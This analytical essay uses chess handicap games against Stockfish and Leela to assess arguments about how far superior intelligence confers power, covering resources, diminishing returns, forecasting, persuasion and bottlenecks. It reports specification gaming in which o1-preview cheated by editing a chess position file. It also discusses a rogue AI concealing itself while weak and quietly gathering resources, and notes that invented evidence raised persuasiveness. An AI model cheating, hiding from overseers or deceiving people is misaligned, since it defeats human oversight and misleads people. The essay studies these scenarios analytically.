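titotal concluded that an amateur could beat Stockfish with an extra queen, and that for any level of intelligence there is a disadvantage too large to overcome. The first claim is true of Stockfish but does not apply to a program built to give queen odds. The Leela developers put their early queen-odds version at 2000 to 2700 on the Lichess scale, depending on the time limit. titotal's rating in Lichess rapid games was 1600. Even against the lower end of that range, the formula gives him an expected score of about 9%, compared with the 90% he achieved against Stockfish.

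Kaufman reported in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a larger network introduced in December 2025 gave the queen-odds version about 50 more points in tests against other bots.

The ratings also give a rough estimate of how badly Stockfish plays when giving odds. Winning one game in ten against a player rated 1600 is a performance of about 1220, nearly 800 points below the weakest level of the early Leela version. At rook odds, Stockfish's results against titotal correspond to a FIDE rating of about 1700, roughly 600 points below Leela's performance in Jerusalem. These comparisons involve different opponents and time limits, and very few games at queen odds. But the differences are so large that titotal's results show only how much material Stockfish could give him, not how much the best possible program could. Stockfish's developers had no reason to make it good at giving odds.

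titotal's broader claim survives, although the comparison he drew with a conflict between people and AI needs separate support. Benjamin won a match with an extra knight, and players in Jerusalem won five games with an extra rook. A program with only a king and three pawns would lose to almost anyone who knows the rules well.

No experiment has yet found the limit. Between March 2024 and January 2025, Leela went from losing to Navara at knight odds to beating Caruana 8½–½, though Caruana had less time than Navara. Leela used about a second per move on a home computer.

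## What do these games show about intelligence outside them?

In Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero's program won most of its games against strong players after starting without a rook, but there must be some handicap that no program could overcome. Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from facts like these. Some expect intelligence to count for more outside chess, because the world offers so many more things to do. Others expect it to count for less, because resources, luck and slow experiments also affect what happens. Every one of these arguments needs at least one premise that chess cannot test, because chess differs from most of the world in several ways:

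| | In chess | Outside chess |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Both players see the whole position | Each side can hide its plans and its strength |
| Chance | None | Luck affects many results |
| Speed | Players take turns | A faster side can act several times before the other responds |
| Resources | Nearly fixed at the start | Either side can gain money, equipment and computing power |
| Allies | None | Either side can recruit helpers or lose them |
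| Experiments | A program can play millions of practice games in hours | One trial can take months or years |
| Actions | Legal moves only | Anything physically possible |

Not all of these differences help the more intelligent side, and other games share some of them. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four professionals, which showed that a program could outplay people even when some cards were hidden. The match lasted 120,000 hands because luck can decide a short one. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides gather resources, see only part of the map and act at the same time. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act because critics had attributed an earlier version's wins partly to bursts of commands that no person could match. Skill clearly helps in such games too, but they still have fixed rules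 and allow millions of practice games.

### More things to do

Yudkowsky and Arbital, the AI safety wiki he helped to found, supply most of the case that open environments reward intelligence more. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A better player's advantage stops growing once the weaker player makes no mistakes that matter.
2. People are further from that point in environments with more possible actions and less regular consequences.
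3. Almost every real activity is such an environment, because it is connected to so many other things.
4. A difference in intelligence that leads only to draws in a small game could therefore be decisive in the world.

Tic-tac-toe supports the first step, because even the most intelligent player can't beat a child who plays carefully. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* defends the third step by listing ways to win a chess game between people. A player can choose a move that is likely to fool the particular opponent, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. For the same reason, *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go.

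Machines have already found routes of this kind. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary algorithm set to build an oscillator out of transistors had instead built a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37% of its games, for instance by changing the file that stored the position, and won about 6% of its games that way. It had almost no chance of winning with legal moves, so editing a file helped it more than any realistic improvement in its chess would have.

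These cases show that real settings can contain options their designers overlooked, but not that such options are usually powerful enough to decide a large conflict. Arbital's own notes mention a pebble thrown on Earth, which affects the moon through gravity but doesn't let anyone usefully control the moon. A connection is useful only to someone who can predict and steer its effects.

Arbital's formal claim is that, unless a superintelligence's options are very restricted, we should assume at least a one in three chance that it is "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that we cannot foresee every strategy it might use. This is also narrower than the fourth step, because a strategy we don't foresee can still fail.

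The value of the extra options depends on how good the rare best ones are. Suppose the values of plans follow a bell curve, and a planner can find the best plan among those it considers. The best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better, so considering a hundred times as many plans increases that advantage by only about half. If instead the chance of a plan being worth more than x falls as 1/x², the best of 10,000 plans is about ten times as good as the best of 100. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the second case, in which a few unusual plans are worth vastly more than all the others. Chess offers little evidence either way, because no result in chess is worth more than a win.

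The evidence from these games for the second step is mixed. In Jones's experiments with Hex, the gap between random and perfect play widened as the board grew. But the range of human skill seems similar in chess and Go, although Go has vastly more positions. Open environments also involve luck, which makes a better player's advantage harder to see in a single contest.

### Resources

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal's argument starts from the premise that for any advantage in intelligence, some advantage in resources is large enough to cancel it. Humanity would start a conflict with nearly all the resources, at least if it discovered the AI early, while the AI still relied on people for electricity and computers. So the more intelligent side would not obviously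 win.

The odds games support the first premise, but most of the argument rests on the second. titotal accepted that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side. He also thought humanity would need far more than the 30% advantage a queen represents, because generals have often won with the smaller army.

One reader replied that detecting a rogue AI is also a contest of intelligence, and that a capable one would not reveal itself while it was weak. This is a serious objection, because in chess both players can see the missing queen from the first move. But the objection depends on the AI already being good at hiding and knowing it needs to hide, and on nobody checking for this. An AI could be very good at science and still make a mistake that gives it away.

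Resources also change during a real conflict. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of its opponents' resources. If its resources grew 10% a month relative to theirs, it would catch up in about six years. If they doubled every month relative to theirs, it would catch up in ten months. titotal's argument therefore works best for a short conflict that starts early, and is much weaker if the AI can quietly earn money or acquire computers for years.

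An advantage in resources also has to be usable. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. Humanity might similarly struggle to use its resources against a more intelligent opponent, because it has never fought one and because an army is of little use against something it cannot find.

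Speed could reduce the value of resources in a similar way. The Leela project estimates that a person needs a rating about 500 points higher in blitz than in a slow game to hold their own against Leela when it starts without a rook. An AI that thinks much faster than people could put them under the same pressure whenever they have to respond at once, but its speed could not make a factory or a ship run any faster.

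titotal suggested that people could fight alongside a less intelligent AI that they control. A thought experiment from Windows on Theory, a blog on theoretical computer science, makes a similar comparison between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI. Its contributors doubt that the second firm would obviously win, because they expect superior information processing to help much more in some fields than in others.

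Human partners no longer add much to the best chess and Go programs, which is discouraging for titotal's proposal. But the proposal only requires people to keep control of the AI, not to improve its decisions, and games don't show whether people can keep control.

### Diminishing returns

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, made a different argument from chess in early 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He showed a graph in which the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. He was responding to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Felten's argument has three premises:

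1. In chess, exponential growth in the inputs produced only steady growth in performance.
2. Designing better machines may be a problem of the same kind.
3. If it is, a more intelligent machine will be only slightly better at designing the next one.

Felten put this into a formula. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, then after a time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there would be no intelligence explosion. He thought the second premise very plausible, but accepted that nobody can know whether it is true.

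A small change to the exponent in the formula greatly changes the result. Suppose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, Iᵃ. If a is ½, intelligence eventually grows as the square of time. If a is 1, it grows exponentially. If a is above 1, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, so it must stop being accurate before then. The dispute is therefore about how quickly better designers produce better designs, which a graph of chess ratings does not measure.

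The shape of the graph also depends on the unit. In Jones's experiments, each doubling of training compute added about 150 Elo points. Returns diminish when measured in Elo, because each further 150 points takes twice as much compute. But a gain of 150 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.4, so doubling the compute more than doubles the odds. Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill. It is a good measure, but there is no evidence that a machine's ability to design other machines follows Elo more closely than it follows the odds of winning.

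In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cited the history of chess programs as one of many pieces of evidence in this dispute. He proposed that each side write down an explicit curve for the return on investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule some out. Explicit curves would help because "diminishing returns" covers everything from growth that nearly stops to growth that remains very fast.

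Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers related arguments by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself instead, producing an equally intelligent AI with almost no effort. It could also use more computers, whereas Naam's calculation keeps the amount of computing fixed.

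Gwern's more important objection is that small advantages can have large consequences. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. People are probably not 113 times as clever as cats by any sensible measure, yet they control the planet. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because people also have hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. But it does show that diminishing returns can still lead to an enormous difference in power.

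In another example, Gwern compares Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with the program Komodo at 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. His calculation ignores draws by treating the expected score as the chance of winning, but the point still holds when draws are included. If Carlsen never won and drew 12% of the games, Komodo would fail to win a match only when all five games were drawn, or about once in 40,000 matches.

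Small advantages add up only if there are many contests or the gains from one carry over to the next. A company that plans its deliveries slightly better every day can grow rich from it. In a conflict decided by one event, an equally small advantage may not affect the outcome.

Gwern also mentions a program that found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The example shows that programs can get close to the best answer to a problem that is extremely hard to solve exactly. It also means no future AI, however intelligent, could shorten that route by more than 0.05%.

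### How much room is there above human performance?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that people are already close to the limit at many important tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and argue that it can remain a tool under human control. One part of their case concerns chess:

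1. AI can far surpass people at a task only if people fall far short of the best possible performance.
2. People do fall far short in chess, because human brains are bad at long calculations.
3. In many other tasks the outcome is partly random, and trained people already do about as well as anyone could.
4. AI will therefore not surpass people at those tasks as it has in chess.

Narayanan states the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and the claim could prove wrong on either task.

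Forecasting shows what such a limit looks like. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, and the second comes from the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with a true probability of 70%, someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected error of 0.25. Someone who says 60% gets 0.22, and a perfect forecaster still gets 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so most of the error remains however good the forecaster is.

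However, the limit applies only to a given amount of information. Suppose a forecaster learns a fact about each such case that raises the probability to 90% in two thirds of them and lowers it to 30% in the rest. The average is still 70%, but the expected error falls from 0.21 to 0.13. An AI that reads every local newspaper might find many such facts. An agent that can influence the event is even less bound by the limit, because it can make the event more likely instead of just predicting it. In chess both players have all the information, so neither possibility arises.

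A difference of 0.01 can also be worth a great deal. If someone keeps selling bets on such events at a price that implies a 60% chance, a bettor who knows that the true chance is 70% can make their money grow fastest in the long run by staking a quarter of it each time. Each win increases the total by a sixth, and each loss reduces it by a quarter. After 100 bets with 70 wins, the bettor has 8.7 times their starting money. Real sellers would soon change the price, but this is the kind of accumulation Gwern has in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the best human forecasters are near the limit and still underestimate what the last small improvement is worth.

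### Forecasting and persuasion

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ForecastBench test had an error of 0.101 on this kind of scale, adjusted for question difficulty, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which leading human and AI forecasters compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. People took the first two places and an AI from a company called Preseen came third, a result the article calls a statistical dead heat.

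That seems fair, because fifty questions are too few to separate good forecasters. If every event had a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster would beat someone who always said 60% in only about 78% of such tournaments. Raising this to 95% would take around 230 independent questions. The standings also changed a lot between seasons. Only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer cup, along with two of the AIs, and Preseen's AI had fallen to 40th.

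These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. They do not show that the best forecasters are near the limit, because a program that was going to pass them would also have to match them first. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or will soon refute, and cites the history of chess as a warning. Someone who saw programs reach the level of human masters in the 1980s could also have concluded that the programs were close to a natural limit.

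*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes a position between the two. It concludes from research on human expertise that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on people through better mental simulation and pattern recognition. These two abilities correspond fairly closely to search and knowledge in chess.

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI Systems Out-persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. So trained people were not close to the limit of persuasiveness in these tests, and the third premise looks wrong for ordinary persuasion.

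The narrower prediction about acting against one's own interests may still be right. A donation costs the giver money, but many people are glad to have made one, and it is quite different from giving a stranger one's savings or helping an AI escape from its owners. A single conversation also gives the target no time to ask a friend or look for the other side of the argument. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the election manipulation many people predicted has not happened. This fits their view that success in an experiment does not automatically lead to influence over society, though failing to observe manipulation does not prove that nobody attempted it.

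An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), partly supports Felten. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model with ten times as much computing increased its effect on people's opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Inventing evidence, which in the table's terms is an action outside the rules, seems to have helped.

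### What else limits progress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that AI could become far more capable than people, but asks what else a task requires. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so training more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He argues that:

1. Most achievements need other inputs besides intelligence.
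2. When intelligence becomes abundant, the scarcest of the other inputs sets the pace.
3. Extra intelligence therefore has limited effects at first, and larger ones later if it finds ways around the shortages.

He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Chess programs face hardly any of them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which needed only hours of practice against itself to surpass every human player, with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo's technology goes back about 20 years, and when the article appeared its cars still did not take passengers on freeways or drive in snow. The company has to test each stage on real roads, while AlphaZero could play a complete game in seconds.

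Amodei nevertheless expects intelligence to speed up biology enormously. He thinks that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that such discoveries could come ten times as fast if the field had many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He takes the delay as evidence that biology lacked ideas more than experiments. His examples are persuasive, but they are all discoveries that worked, so they don't show how many equally promising ideas would have wasted years of laboratory time.

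If discovery became ten times as fast, the effect on overall progress would depend on whether the other half of the work had to wait for it. If the two halves contribute separately, progress becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. If every project needs both kinds of work, one after the other, and each takes half the time, progress becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times as fast.

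In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic objected that Amodei describes AIs that work much faster than people but not ones that are radically more intelligent, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Another contributor answered part of this objection by pointing to a footnote in which Amodei says AI will probably help build better AI, but other inputs will eventually limit the effect. However, Amodei also expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster tests in a dish, and he does not estimate how long that would take.

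In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether better advice is enough for people without practical skills. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from either language models or the internet alone. The tasks together represented the main steps in building a virus from genetic material. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

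This gives some support to Amodei's position, since good advice did not replace practical experience in the time available. But the percentages for the full sequence represent only about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a considerable benefit. A pooled estimate put success on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate without language models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

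Software should be an easier case for AI, because a programmer can test most code within seconds. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

This could happen because coding is only part of the work on a release. If coding takes up a share s of that work and becomes k times as fast, releases become 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times as frequent. A 180% increase in activity makes k equal to 2.8, and releases would then rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% until something also sped up the remaining work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to publish. This calculation treats activity as a measure of speed, which is doubtful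 because programmers may also be writing more code than they need.

Amodei's position fits these figures best of the five, at least in the short run. The figures are weak evidence about the long run, because AI may take over the remaining work too. Downloads are harder to increase, because they depend on how much new software people want and have time to try. A better program may gain users only by taking them from another.
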